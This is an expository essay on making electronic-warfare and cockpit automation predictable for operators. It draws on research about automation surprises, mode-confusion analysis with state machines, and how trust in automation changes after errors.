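# Transparent and predictable automation for operators who see the world only through automated systems

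## What the operator sees, and four properties the automation should have

In electronic warfare, armed forces contest the radio spectrum by listening for each other's radars and radios, trying to disrupt them, and protecting their own. The listening part, called electronic support, detects, locates and identifies radio and radar emissions without transmitting. Ships, aircraft and ground stations have equipment for it. The operator usually works from a screen of symbols and cannot see the radars they represent.

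Most people who supervise automation can also see the world without it. A driver whose navigation software announces a turn that does not exist can look at the road. An electronic support operator mostly can't make a similar check, because radio pulses are invisible, arrive by the thousand every second, and become meaningful only after software has processed them. So when the software does something unexpected, or fails to do something expected (an automation surprise), the operator has little to compare it against. Designers who want such an operator to be able to predict the automation first need to know what the software does between the antenna and the screen, including what it discards.

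### From a radio pulse to a symbol

Suppose a ship beyond the horizon switches on its radar. *Incremental Deinterleaving of Radar Emitters* (Scholl and Brüggenwirth, 2023) divides the signal processing into detecting the pulses, sorting them by emitter, and classifying each emitter. Most systems then estimate where each emitter is.

The receiver has to listen across a very wide band because nobody knows which frequency the next radar will use. According to USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, a band ten times wider makes the receiver about ten times less sensitive. The receiver can still detect radars because a radar's main beam travels only one way to reach it and so arrives strong. But a signal too weak to rise above the noise leaves no record, so the operator can't later tell whether it was too faint to detect or absent.

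For each pulse that gets through, the receiver writes a short record called the pulse descriptor word. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) lists five standard entries: time of arrival, radio frequency, duration, direction and strength. Some receivers also record details such as modulation inside the pulse. The receiver then discards the waveform, which carries a distinctive mark left by small differences in each transmitter's hardware. *BladeSEI* (2026), which presents a dataset of radar signals for studying these marks, describes how they could help where ordinary sorting works poorly. An operator whose system kept only the five standard entries cannot check for these marks later.

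The records now form one stream, with the ship's pulses scattered among those of every other radar in range. Separating the stream by radar is called deinterleaving. The software usually groups records that share a frequency, direction and duration, then subtracts successive arrival times within each group to find the interval at which that radar repeats its pulses. It then condenses each group into a single description of an emitter. This step loses the individual pulses and the information about which pulse went into which group.

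Sorting can mistakenly merge two radars into one or split one into several, and either way the operator sees clean-looking symbols. Merging is a particular risk when both radars lie in the same direction, which *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) lists among the cases where existing methods may fall short. Some radars change their characteristics from pulse to pulse, and *BladeSEI* notes that this defeats conventional sorting and can raise the apparent number of emitters.

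How often this happens in service is not public, because armed forces classify their recordings. In research, Agnihotri and Kaur tested a neural network on an open synthetic dataset from the Alan Turing Institute, using 1,849 stretches of 256 pulses with about nine radars active in each. Their best version reached an F1 score of 0.58. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and it falls when the software leaves out pulses that belong to a radar or includes pulses that don't. On separate artificial streams, the same version scored 0.80 with a tenth of the pulses missing and 0.73 under the harshest mix of noise. These results don't measure the performance of any fielded system, but they suggest that sorting quality varies a lot with the scene, and a symbol looks the same whether the sorting behind it was good or poor.

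The method also labels pulses that fit no group as noise. With the chosen settings, a group needs at least three pulses, so if a radar contributes only two to a given stretch, they are either labeled as noise or grouped with another radar's pulses. This is a sensible way to reject clutter, but the operator never learns what the software rejected.

The software next compares the new signal with the emitter library, a set of stored signal descriptions. If the ship's radar matches an entry, the software gives it that entry's name. Scholl and Brüggenwirth call successful sorting a prerequisite for accurate classification. The software compares a badly formed group with the library as if it were a real radar. A symbol with one name also doesn't show how close the match was or which entry came second. Some evidence also never gets collected. USAFA ECE describes a processor that takes the quick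 measurements first and stops as soon as it can identify the radar, which may be before it has timed the sweep of the radar's beam.

*Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare System* (Dyess, 1992) studied the AN/SLQ-32(V), a console then in use on about 400 US Navy ships. When a radar had no matching entry in its on-board library, the console showed it as "unknown". That is better than a forced guess, but it could mean a radar nobody has catalogued, a catalogued radar missing from that library, or a sorting error.

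Then there is the question of where the ship is. Simple warning receivers compare how loud a pulse is in antennas that point different ways, which is good enough to name a quadrant. More precise systems use the fact that a wave arriving at an angle reaches one antenna slightly later than its neighbour. For two antennas a distance $d$ apart, a wavelength $\lambda$ and an arrival angle $\theta$, the phase difference is

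$$\Delta\phi = \frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\sin\theta$$

Moving the antennas further apart makes the bearing more precise. But a phase meter cannot distinguish a given phase difference from the same difference plus a full turn, so a widely spaced pair can produce what USAFA ECE's *Reading — Angle of Arrival* describes as a very fine bearing that may be wrong. For example, if the antennas are five wavelengths apart and the meter reads zero, the source could be straight ahead, or about 12, 24, 37 or 53 degrees to either side. Designers add a closely spaced pair, whose coarse bearing lets the system choose among these candidates. If the system chooses the wrong one, the operator sees a single precise bearing and none of the alternatives.

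Even a correct bearing gives only a line, and the ship could be anywhere along it. A second receiver somewhere else supplies a second line, and the point where the two cross is a position, or fix. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Triangulation and Fusion* explains that the angle at which the lines cross largely determines the error. Near a right angle, the uncertainty is a compact patch, while at a shallow angle it stretches into a long sliver towards and away from the receivers. A display that draws a dot in both cases hides this difference from the operator. The reading also points out that crossing two bearings assumes both receivers detected the same radar. If the software pairs one receiver's bearing on our ship with the other's bearing on a different vessel, the lines still cross somewhere, producing a "ghost", a precise-looking position for an emitter that does not exist. With a third receiver,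 a wrong bearing shows up because it misses the point where the others meet, but this helps the operator only if the system acts on the mismatch or displays it.

These difficulties also arise in real systems. In 2024, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported on EPAWSS, the warning and self-protection system of the F-15E fighter. It judged the system effective under the conditions the test ranges could produce, but found that radar warning and geolocation needed improvement and that the ranges did not represent a modern threat environment.

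The ship's radar finally appears to the operator as a symbol. On the console that Dyess studied, the symbol's direction from the centre of a round display gave the bearing. Its distance from the centre gave the emitter's category, with concentric rings separating missiles, friendly emitters, and hostile or unknown ones. A newcomer would naturally read that distance as range, but the display held no range information, so the operator had to get it from people at other consoles.

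An empty screen is even harder to interpret. USAFA ECE calls a quiet scope "an ambiguous report, not a safe sky". A radar may be too faint to register or may have stopped transmitting, and some sensors never transmit.

### What the operator could still check

The operators Dyess studied could work around the automation by listening to a signal, viewing it on an oscilloscope, measuring it with a separate analyser, and searching printed catalogues for radars that fitted. In his breakdown of attention while identifying one new emitter, 63% went to the catalogues, 20% to the console, 11% to the analyser, and 6% to the oscilloscope and the sound. The catalogues took the most attention because the console's library held only a small portion of the emitters known worldwide.

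All of this checking began when a new symbol appeared and the operator selected it. It could therefore catch a wrong name, but it was much less useful against an omission, because a radar that the system had missed or merged into another had no symbol of its own to select. The console is also more than thirty years old. Modern receivers digitise the band and leave more of the selecting and classifying to software, so what the software shows the operator matters more.

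### Mode, mental model, trust and reliance

A few terms from the study of automation help to say what goes wrong here, and the signal chain supplies an example of each.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to the same input. Specialists also use "mode" to describe whether a radar is searching or tracking, but that is a state of the emitter. The console's audible alarm had two modes, on and off. A signal that matched a missile in the library should have produced a symbol in either mode, and a sound only when the alarm was on. On 17 May 1987 (the thesis misprints the year as 1986), two missiles struck the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. As Dyess recounts, the console operator had switched the alarm off because frequent signals kept triggering it and pulling him away from other work. He said that he never saw a missile symbol. The Navy concluded that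 the equipment had worked properly and that the operator missed the missiles because the alarm was off and he was distracted.

A mental model is the operator's working idea of what the automation does and will do next. "One symbol means one radar" is a reasonable mental model that probably works well on a quiet day. It fails when a radar changes its characteristics between pulses and the sorting software mistakes it for several radars, so one ship looks like three.

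Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. For example, an operator perceives a new symbol and its bearing, understands that it belongs to a warship someone reported an hour ago, and projects that the ship's radar may soon stop searching and start tracking. An operator can get one level right and the next wrong. If the symbol vanishes, the operator may perceive the change but wrongly conclude that the ship has left, and the projection will then be wrong too.

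Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is what the operator does with the automation, such as using it, checking it or switching it off. The operators Dyess interviewed commonly worried that the automatic functions made errors, above all in identifying emitters, which is a matter of trust. Most also said they rarely used those functions and preferred to work by hand, which is a matter of reliance. Trust and reliance often move together, but they don't have to. The Stark's operator turned off an alarm because it interrupted him, and nothing in his account suggests that he thought its matches were wrong. A designer who inferred distrust from the switch position alone would probably try to make the matches more accurate instead of reducing the interruptions.

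The operator's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the automation performs in the situation at hand. The chain makes this hard because performance depends on how crowded the band is, what the library holds and how the bearings cross, and the operator can't see any of these from a symbol alone.

### The 2002 paper

In October 2002, Cook, Cranmer, Adams and Angus presented a paper on electronic-warfare automation at a NATO symposium in Warsaw. They argued that when an operator and automation perform badly together, the weakness is often in the system rather than the human. The later discussion centers on four properties taken from this paper.

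The older console gives this some support. Its operators spent most of their attention on printed catalogues because the machine's library was too small, which was not really the operators' fault. The Stark case is more contested. The Navy blamed the operator, but the alarm sounded so often that one of the ship's most experienced operators silenced it, which looks like a design fault as well. Whether one blames the operator or the design depends on how far back one traces the causes. The paper also uses "often" loosely and does not count cases.

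The authors ask designers to attend to universality, transparency, criticality and pace.

Automation has universality if it does what it is said to do in every case the operator expects it to cover. For example, an identification function lacks universality if it handles one family of radars well and another badly, with no outward sign of the difference.

Transparency means the operator can see the automation's state, reasons, intentions and limits, at whatever level of detail they want. In the signal chain, that might mean being able to call up the second-best library match or the area of uncertainty around a fix.

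Criticality is how much is at risk if an action is wrong, late or omitted. Mislabelling a distant navigation radar does little harm, but missing a missile can lead to the loss of the ship. Strictly, criticality describes the task more than the software, and the paper's table of automation strategies is an attempt to bring it into the design.

Pace is the rate at which the automation presents events and requires decisions. In the busiest scene Dyess simulated, four new emitters appeared every 30 seconds, and each might need the checking routine described above.

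The paper argues for these properties but reports no experiment, such as a comparison of how operators fared with more and less transparent systems. That doesn't make the properties wrong, and they line up well with the places where the chain loses information. But the evidence for each of them, and for the paper's reasoning about simple and complex automation, has to come from elsewhere.

Sands, who wrote the evaluation report on the symposium, observed that people who see the world through automation become less tolerant of its unusual states, which makes the matter especially pressing for them. This is an evaluator's remark, not a measurement, but the signal chain suggests why it might be so. Someone with a second view can treat odd behaviour as a local glitch and carry on. For an operator without one, a single inexplicable symbol raises doubts about all the others, since the same software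 produced them.

His report also defines universality differently from the paper it evaluates. Cook and colleagues ask for equal effectiveness across all relevant threats, while Sands asks that the system behave as stated every time. A system can meet either definition and fail the other.

A system that identifies ground radars dependably, does not attempt ship radars, and makes this clear satisfies Sands, because it always behaves as described. If ship radars are among the relevant threats, though, it fails the paper's test of being equally effective against all of them. A system that identifies each relevant type of radar correctly seven times in ten (an invented figure) passes that test, yet it gives the operator a wrong name three times in ten.

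The paper's version requires performance that could be very expensive or impossible to achieve, because some emitters are harder to sort and identify than others. Sands's version requires the system's behaviour to match its description, which a designer can sometimes achieve by narrowing the description. Sands's version seems more useful for predictability, provided the description is the one the operator has in mind. A limit stated on page 200 of a manual doesn't help an operator who expects the system to cover ship radars and takes the absence of a symbol to mean the absence of a ship.

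## Finding where the automation will surprise its operators

Designers who want automation to work the way operators think it does have to find the places where it doesn't, preferably before operators encounter them. Most of the research on this comes from airline cockpits, where psychologists can watch crews in simulators and read their incident reports. Pilots can check an autopilot against the altimeter, compass and airspeed indicator, so the cockpit findings probably understate how long a mismatch can go unnoticed by operators who see only symbols on a screen.

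### How a surprise develops

A surprise usually starts well before anyone notices it. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), it begins when something, such as a mistaken input or a mode change the automation makes on its own, creates a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set up to do. If the change is hard to notice on the displays, the crew keeps basing inputs on an outdated understanding, and the gap can grow. Crews generally discover the gap from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

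*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) includes one pilot's report of being surprised by the automation. A crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so, but left 31,000 feet in the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. When the aircraft later reached the point where the display showed that its descent would begin, it stayed level. While the pilots worked out why, their speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The dive set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

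Nothing in the computer had failed. The old figure caused no visible trouble during cruise, so the crew had no reason to think about it until the descent did not start.

Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Electronic support software regroups pulses and renames symbols without any instruction, and it shows little of how it did so. It can therefore meet the first and third conditions regardless of what the operator knows.

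### What experienced pilots did not know

To find out what surprised pilots in service, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The most common complaints concerned vertical navigation, the function that manages climbs and descents along a computed path. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did. Another 54 reports concerned entries the computer rejected, often because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software at once.

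Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the aircraft's speed drifts out of its target range, and the autopilot switches by itself to a mode that protects the speed. This can dramatically change the rate of climb.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to do so. The replies are therefore useful for identifying kinds of surprise, but the counts are a poor estimate of how often they happen.

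The questionnaire also asked pilots whether the system still had modes and features they did not understand, and 45% agreed that it did. Among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours of airline flying on the type, 28% disagreed, compared with 67% of those with more. Experience may therefore close these gaps in understanding.

A simulator study by the same researchers casts doubt on this. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around difficulties identified in the questionnaire and in their observations of training, and questioned the pilots during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. On seven other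 tasks, more than 14 of the 20 showed deficiencies.

One of these was abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards takeoff power, and if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection when they described the procedure. Of the four who included it, one did not know why it mattered.

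In another test, the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods suggest that removing an indication may be a poor way to show that something is wrong. Electronic support displays often have no other way to show it. When the system stops detecting a radar, the radar's symbol disappears.

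The experienced pilots did clearly better than the trainees on only three tasks. So time on the aircraft seems to have raised pilots' confidence more than it improved their understanding, though the questionnaire and the simulator study used different samples. One participant told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot can avoid the difficult parts of the system by sticking to a few familiar methods, and then nothing reveals what the pilot doesn't understand. The failure rates apply to hard cases, because the researchers chose events they expected to cause trouble.

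The same two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation on the Airbus A320, a more advanced aircraft whose automation has more autonomy and authority. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, but pilots appeared to have more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, while the automation did something undesirable. This may be because the system did more by itself and its parts were more tightly linked. If so, making automation more capable doesn't remove surprises, and it shifts more of the operator's work to noticing when to intervene, which is the part an electronic support operator is in the worst position to do.

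### A wrong model, or missing information

In the abandoned takeoff, the pilots did not know a rule about the autothrottle. When the glideslope vanished, the rule hardly mattered, because the pilots had not noticed that the automation's state had changed. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* treats inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state as the two main causes of surprise, and argues that no single remedy can address both.

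Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe provide evidence in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* that mental models fail by themselves. They asked airline pilots to explain events in which a correctly working autopilot had surprised a crew, and analysed 178 questionnaires. The pilots were not flying at the time, and they had written descriptions of what the crew and the aircraft had done. In the easiest case, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations for why an aircraft overshot the radio beam marking the runway's centreline after a sharp turn. Only 21% did so in the hardest case, in which a properly programmed descent missed its altitude restrictions.

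The researchers attribute the difference to complexity. An aircraft that turns too late will overshoot when a human is flying too, so pilots can work out the easy case from their own flying. The descent depends on calculations inside the computer that have no equivalent in manual flying. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who would do well, which fits the simulator results.

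If an operator's model of the automation is wrong, the remedy is better teaching or simpler machine logic. Mauro and colleagues recommend that pilots learn, for each mode, what it controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or fails to reach that target. This seems a good template for an electronic support manual. For an automatic identification function, the manual would cover which symbols the function may rename, which measurements it compares, what counts as a match, and what it does when nothing matches.

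When operators understand the automation but lack the information to apply that understanding, training does little and the display has to change. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 234 surprises that crews had reported to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In many cases, the pilots had programmed something other than what they intended, and the automation carried it out. Trippe and Mauro therefore recommend displays that predict the flight path, so that pilots can see the effect of a wrong entry before the aircraft acts on it.

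A pilot's action triggered the surprise in 66% of the 213 cases with an identifiable trigger. In 72% of those, the pilot was responding to something else, usually an instruction from air traffic control and sometimes an equipment problem, so the pilots were less at fault than the 66% figure suggests. Over half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when such instructions are frequent.

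A designer can often tell the two causes apart by showing an operator the full state of the automation on paper, without time pressure, and asking what it will do next. If the operator answers correctly but is still surprised at the console, the display is the more likely cause. If the answer is wrong, a clearer display of the same facts probably won't be enough.

### Overtrust as a rival explanation

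Some researchers put more weight on the operator's attitude. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, operators who trust automation too much become complacent, stop checking it properly, and lose situation awareness. A rival model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field starts from the complexity of the situation. In their model, operators interpret what they see through their current understanding until something fits so badly that they have to revise that understanding.

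De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to test the two models against each other with a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent surprise. They reasoned that if overtrust were the cause, a surprise should sharply reduce trust, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal the problem, and pilots should blame overtrust or poor situation awareness. But 59% reported no change in trust, and 89% had noticed the problem themselves. Pilots most often named a system malfunction as a cause (63% of events), followed by wrong manual input (24%) and lack of system knowledge (19%). De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data fit the second model.

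The evidence is weaker than this suggests. A survey of remembered surprises leaves out any that the pilot never discovered, which inflates the share that pilots caught themselves. Incident reports give a different picture for some errors. Trippe and Mauro found that when an aircraft strayed off course, air traffic control noticed before the pilots 63% of the time. The statistical tests also show only that the answers were not spread evenly over the options, which doesn't distinguish between the models.

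The percentages for causes have different denominators. Pilots could name several reasons, and De Boer and Dekker's 12% for overtrust is 38 of the 315 reasons given. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21%. The 63% for malfunctions can only be a share of events, and the 19% for lack of knowledge appears to be one too. If so, pilots blamed overtrust about as often as lack of knowledge.

The case for the second model then depends heavily on the malfunctions. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret these as misunderstandings, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. Many probably were misunderstandings, but by reinterpreting them this way, De Boer and Dekker assume much of what the survey was meant to test.

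The survey does support the more modest conclusion that pilots who fly these aircraft every day are still surprised by them, and that most don't attribute this to having trusted the automation too much. In *Automation surprise*, the first report on the same survey, De Boer and Hurts estimate that pilots experience about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. Designers therefore have reason to look for faults in the logic and the displays before asking operators to be more vigilant.

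### Comparing the machine with the operator's model on paper

If a surprise comes from a mismatch between two sets of rules, a designer can write both down and compare them. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, describe how. They represent both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for moving between them. The procedure goes roughly like this:

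1. List the events that can change the machine's state. Include the operator's actions and also things that happen without the operator, such as an aircraft nearing its target altitude.
2. For each state and each event, write down the state that follows.
3. Write a second, simpler table of the same kind for the operator's mental model. Nobody can read this out of a person's head, but training material is a good source, since its purpose is to give operators such a model.
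4. Decide which machine states count as matching each state in the operator's table.
5. Start both tables in matching states and apply every event. Do the same from each new pair of states until no new pairs appear. Any pair that doesn't match is a potential surprise, and the events leading to it are the scenario.

The operator's table is supposed to leave things out, and the comparison shows which omissions are safe. A driver doesn't need to know how a gearbox works, and a pilot can safely ignore a mode if ignoring it never leads to a wrong prediction.

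The worked example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions in DC-9s and MD-88s. The MD-88's autopilot has a pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. The pilot can separately arm an altitude limit so that the aircraft levels off at a chosen altitude instead of climbing indefinitely. The autopilot automatically enters a capture mode near that altitude to level off smoothly.

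In simplified form, the two sets of rules are:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms the limit | Limit armed | Limit on |
| Pilot selects vertical speed or airspeed | Enters that pitch mode, leaving any other | Climb changes, limit stays on |
| Aircraft nears the altitude with the limit armed | Enters capture mode and disarms the limit | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude in capture mode | Holds the altitude | Aircraft levels off, limit off |

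Disarming the limit during capture does no harm by itself, because capture mode will level the aircraft anyway. So "limit armed" and "in capture mode" both match "limit on" in the pilot's model. But if something takes the autopilot out of capture mode early, the limit is no longer armed and the aircraft can fly past it.

One crew had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet, and their flight followed this path through the tables:

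| Event | Pitch mode | Limit armed | Will it level off? | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and a vertical speed | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captain selects airspeed mode, passing 4,000 feet | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot begins the capture | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusts the vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

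The surprise is in the last row. A few seconds earlier, the same adjustment would have changed only the rate of climb, but now it also cancelled the capture and left the aircraft with no altitude limit. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

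The captain's explanation was wrong. The limit had armed, but the autopilot then disarmed it. A pilot who accepts the captain's explanation will check the arming more carefully next time, but that check would not have helped here. Such misunderstandings are common. Mauro and colleagues described to pilots a related case in which an aircraft kept climbing after a pilot changed the target altitude during capture, and 42% of those asked could not give an acceptable explanation.

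### Testing the repair

A table this small can be checked by hand. For larger ones, a program called a model checker can try every sequence of events. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) ran the MD-88 example through a model checker, which found the captain's scenario in about a quarter of a second.

The program Rushby used was more useful for checking repairs. Leveson and Palmer had found the original problem by hand, looking for design features known to cause errors, such as mode changes that happen without an operator's action. This is a good quick screen. They suggested keeping the limit armed until the autopilot holds the altitude. When Rushby made this change, the program found a new mismatch. Pressing altitude hold during the climb now disarmed the limit, but in the pilot's model the limit stayed armed.

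Rushby corrected that mismatch, and the program found another. If the pilot pressed the arming button again during capture, intending to cancel the limit, the limit disarmed but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during capture. After this, the program checked all seven remaining combinations of states and found no mismatch.

Rushby's last change blocks the button in both tables, so the clean result assumes the pilot knows that pressing it has no effect. A pilot who presses the button without knowing this will believe that the limit is off and be surprised when the aircraft levels off. The repair therefore needs a line in the training material or a signal that the press had no effect. Rushby also did not check his tables against the real autopilot, so the repairs illustrate the method and are not advice about the MD-88.

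He used the same approach to test a display. He added an event in which the pilot misremembers whether the limit is on, and the program found many mismatches. When he then added a light showing whether the limit was armed and had the simulated pilot read it before every action, the mismatches that followed pilot actions disappeared.

This result depends on an assumption in Rushby's model that the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, so nothing can change in between. The real crew had a similar indicator, a small window that went blank when the limit disarmed, but it went blank only a tenth of a second before the captain moved the control, which is too fast for anyone to read. If reading and acting are separate steps, the capture can begin between them, and the original design fails even with a careful pilot and a perfect light. The repaired logic still works in this case because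 the limit is still armed after the adjustment. Changing the logic is safer than adding an indicator when the automation can change state just before an operator acts.

The same pattern could easily occur in electronic support. Suppose a console lets the operator put a watch on a symbol, so that a tone sounds if that radar's signal changes. The console attaches the watch to its internal record of the emitter. Occasionally the software classifies two records as the same radar, deletes both and creates a new one, and the watch is deleted with the old record. The operator expects a watch to stay on until they remove it.

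The mismatch appears if the operator sets a watch, the software merges the records, and the signal then changes. The operator expects a tone, but the console stays silent. In the cockpit, the altimeter eventually revealed the mistake, but here the operator would take the silence to mean that nothing had changed and might never find out otherwise. A designer who finds this problem on paper can have the software transfer the watch to the new record.

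### What the comparison misses

The comparison works only on what someone has written in the tables, so it can miss an operator's mistaken belief that nobody thought to include. Rushby points out that the method also leaves out operators who can't recall the right model or have too much else to attend to. The method would have found little wrong on the USS Stark, where the operator knew how the alarm switch worked but was distracted.

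Sensor faults are another gap. The MD-88 table includes the event "aircraft nears the altitude" and assumes it is reported correctly. If the altimeter is wrong, the autopilot can follow every rule in the table and still level off at the wrong height. Such faults do cause surprises. Trippe and Mauro traced six of ten unexpected autopilot disconnections to aircraft systems outside the automatic flight system. A designer can add an event such as "altimeter reads 500 feet too high" (an invented figure), but this covers only the faults someone has thought of.

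This gap is wider in electronic support than in a cockpit, because sorting errors pass through the later stages without breaking any rule in the table. Comparing tables therefore works well for alarms, watches, filters and handoffs, where the console follows definite rules, but much less well for predicting when the console will misread signals.

Learned components make the problem harder, because a neural network that sorts pulses has no readable table of states to copy. A designer can still represent it as an event that may deliver any grouping, right or wrong, at any time, much as Rushby let the pilot's memory fail at any time. The comparison then shows whether the rest of the console responds to a bad grouping as the operator would expect. To learn which scenes produce bad groupings, the designer has to run the network on many recorded or simulated signals and then test it with operators.

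## What a surprise does to trust and use

Comparing tables on paper will not catch every mismatch, so some will surprise operators. After a surprise, an operator has to decide how much to trust the next symbol, usually without any way to check it. Psychologists have studied this decision mainly in simulated factories and drone missions, where the experimenter knows exactly when the automation is wrong.

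### Why an unexpected error can cost more

Suppose one direction finder always reads five degrees too far to the right, and another is never more than two degrees off but errs differently each time. An operator who knows about the constant error can subtract five degrees from each reading. The second instrument's uncorrected bearings are more accurate, but the operator can't correct them or tell which ones to doubt.

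People seem to trust automation less when its faults are unpredictable. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, review experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results affected operators' trust more than a large, constant one. They also cite evidence that people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that operators can lose trust in automation that performs well if it does something they didn't expect.

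One explanation is that an expected error leaves the operator's mental model intact. If the software misnames ten radars, all from a family that operators already knew it confused, they learn very little. If the ten errors have no apparent pattern, operators learn that their mental model is wrong but not where, so they have reason to doubt correct names too.

Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, adapted an account of how trust grows between people in close relationships. Trust starts with predictability, when the operator can anticipate what the machine will do next. Dependability follows once the machine has behaved consistently enough for the operator to consider it generally reliable. The last stage is faith, a willingness to rely on the machine beyond what the operator has seen it do. On this account, a surprise is harmful because it damages predictability, which the later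 stages build on.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested these ideas in two experiments with a simulated process plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. But the stages of trust appeared in the opposite order, with faith first and predictability last.

Lee and See argue that people use three kinds of evidence as each becomes available: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A newcomer who has read the manual knows the purpose but has not seen the automation work, so trust can begin as something close to faith.

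This version fits electronic support better. Performance would be the software's record of naming radars correctly, which the operator rarely sees, so trust has to rest on process and purpose. Any wrong name changes the record, but one that surprises the operator also suggests that they have misunderstood the process. Lee and See add that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, which is a concern for an operator who already lacks one of the three bases.

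The experimental evidence for this is not very solid. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists only one replication, a 2021 attempt whose data patterns did not match Muir and Moray's. The finding that unpredictable faults do more harm doesn't depend on their results alone, since Lee and See also cite a later experiment by Moray and colleagues. Still, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

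### Taking over by hand

In 1992, Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant who could run it automatically or by hand. They introduced faults and tracked the operators' trust and choice of control. According to Lee and See, trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered gradually. With a permanent fault, it fell until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Trust did not fully recover even after the automation became reliable again.

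Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series equation in which a fault's effect is largest immediately and then shrinks. In their 1994 follow-up, an equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation.

Self-confidence also influenced whether operators used the automation. They leaned towards manual control when they trusted the automation little and were confident in their own ability, and towards automatic control when their self-confidence was low. Lee and See describe a similar pattern among drivers, whose trust in a navigation aid and use of it fell more after errors in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one.

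Electronic support operators always depend on software because nobody can sort the pulses by hand. For them, "manual control" means ignoring a symbol, measuring one signal separately, or asking someone at another console. Because these alternatives are worse, operators may keep using software they no longer trust.

Operators who switch automation off also lose the chance to see it work. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in the pasteurisation plant, where an operator running a pump by hand couldn't see how the automatic controller would have done. They point out that when automation only gathers information, people can watch its output without acting on it and compare it with the raw data. Electronic support software mostly gathers information, so it ought to have this advantage. But if the console doesn't keep or show the raw data, operators can check only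 whether the software's output is consistent, not whether it is correct.

### Explanations and easy mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson, Pomranky and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

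The explanation presumably worked by turning a surprise into an expected error, but it raised trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. This makes sense, because knowing why an aid makes errors doesn't mean knowing how often it makes them. An operator told that the software sometimes merges two radars in the same direction could be equally reassured whether this happens once in a hundred cases or once in three (invented figures).

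An explanation of an error is therefore safer if it also includes how often the error happens and under what conditions. An operator who knows that merging happens when two radars lie within a few degrees of each other can excuse an error there and still trust the software less after an error elsewhere. Designers must separately decide how much of this to display and when.

Trust and use also depend on which tasks the automation gets wrong. In two target-detection experiments, psychologists varied whether an aid failed on targets that people could find easily or only on difficult ones. People whose aid had failed on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they most needed help.

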